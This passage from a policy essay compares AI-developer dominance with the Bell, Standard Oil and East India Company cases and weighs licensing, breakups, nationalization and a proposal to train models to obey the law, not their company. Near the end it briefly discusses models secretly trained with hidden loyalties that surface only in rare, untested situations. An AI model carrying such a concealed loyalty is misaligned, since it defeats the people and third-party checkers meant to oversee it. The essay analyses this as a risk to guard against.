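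Compulsory licensing worked in 1956 for inventors who could sell to customers outside the Bell System, but failed for telephone equipment makers who could not. AI developers do not control most of the businesses that would buy their models, so competitors who licensed the technology would mostly be able to find customers. Cotra's first proposal, a version of this remedy, would require developers to offer any model they use internally for sale to anyone. Competitors could then use the leader's best model in their own research, and the government could use it for defence.

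A rule requiring developers to sell a model before relying on it internally would be difficult to apply because some models are dangerous to sell. The government stopped wider access in June. The rule could limit sales to approved buyers, but then officials would decide who gets the advantage. It would also have to address price, because a developer could comply by setting a price nobody would pay. Regulators had a similar problem with Western Electric. The rule might still be useful if it led developers to wait for better safeguards before selling a model and relying on it internally.

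For countries that depend on foreign models, *The Invisible Charter* proposes fairer access to computing power, mandatory disclosure of how models behave, and rules that let a country switch suppliers. The switching rules come closest to what Bell's competitors needed, which was a connection to the network, but they help only if another supplier is available.

Breaking up an AI developer would be hard to justify now. Standard Oil and Bell each dominated a market and consisted largely of regional businesses that could run separately. At least three developers make comparable AI models, and a single model can't be split by region. A government could instead separate models from other businesses under the same owner, such as cloud computing. William Baxter took a similar approach when he separated Bell's local network from its long-distance service.

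Chesterman says only China has succeeded in breaking up technology companies. Its campaign of 2020 to 2023 split Alibaba into six parts and erased trillions of dollars in market value, a loss he thinks Washington or Brussels might not accept. Delay is another problem, since the Bell case took almost ten years from lawsuit to division. Cotra adds that keeping several companies level would leave each less time to make its AI safe.

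### Nationalization and whom AI obeys

Some critics want the state to take over the developers entirely. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The argument is serious if the comparison with weapons is right, since few people would let a private company keep a nuclear arsenal. Voters can also remove a government, but not a company's chief executive.

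The Crown could take over India in 1858 because it also took over the Company's army and most of its staff. A government that seized an AI developer would get the computers and the models, but the researchers could resign and join a competitor. If the government kept the old managers to prevent this, the result might resemble 1918, when the US government officially controlled the telephone system but Bell's managers still ran it.

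The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dismisses proposals to nationalize AI on the grounds that similar ones appear with every major technology. This objection is weak because earlier technologies may have been less dangerous. A better objection is that nationalization would concentrate power further. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that power over AI can gather in states as well as in companies, with similar results for everyone else. A government already has police, prisons and taxes, and if AI did more of its work, it would need fewer officials and soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order.

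Linch, a reader of Cotra's post, thinks partial or full nationalization is more likely than a company overpowering the state. Under nationalization, the executive branch would decide which models to release and specify in detail what goals they serve. The June restrictions were a small step in that direction, since officials chose who could use Mythos 5.

Cotra's second proposal also applies to this danger, although she aimed it at companies. She would require developers to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them otherwise. A model that followed the law would in principle refuse an illegal order from either a company or a president.

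Obeying the law is harder to specify than obeying an employer. Statutes are vague, courts disagree about them, and a model with customers in many countries would need a way to determine whose law applies. The law also permits some of what people fear, such as the data purchases that concerned Amodei. A hidden loyalty might appear only in rare situations that testers had not thought of. Cotra says both of her proposals would need a third party to check that companies comply. The second proposal could protect people from a government too only if that government could not dismiss the checkers.
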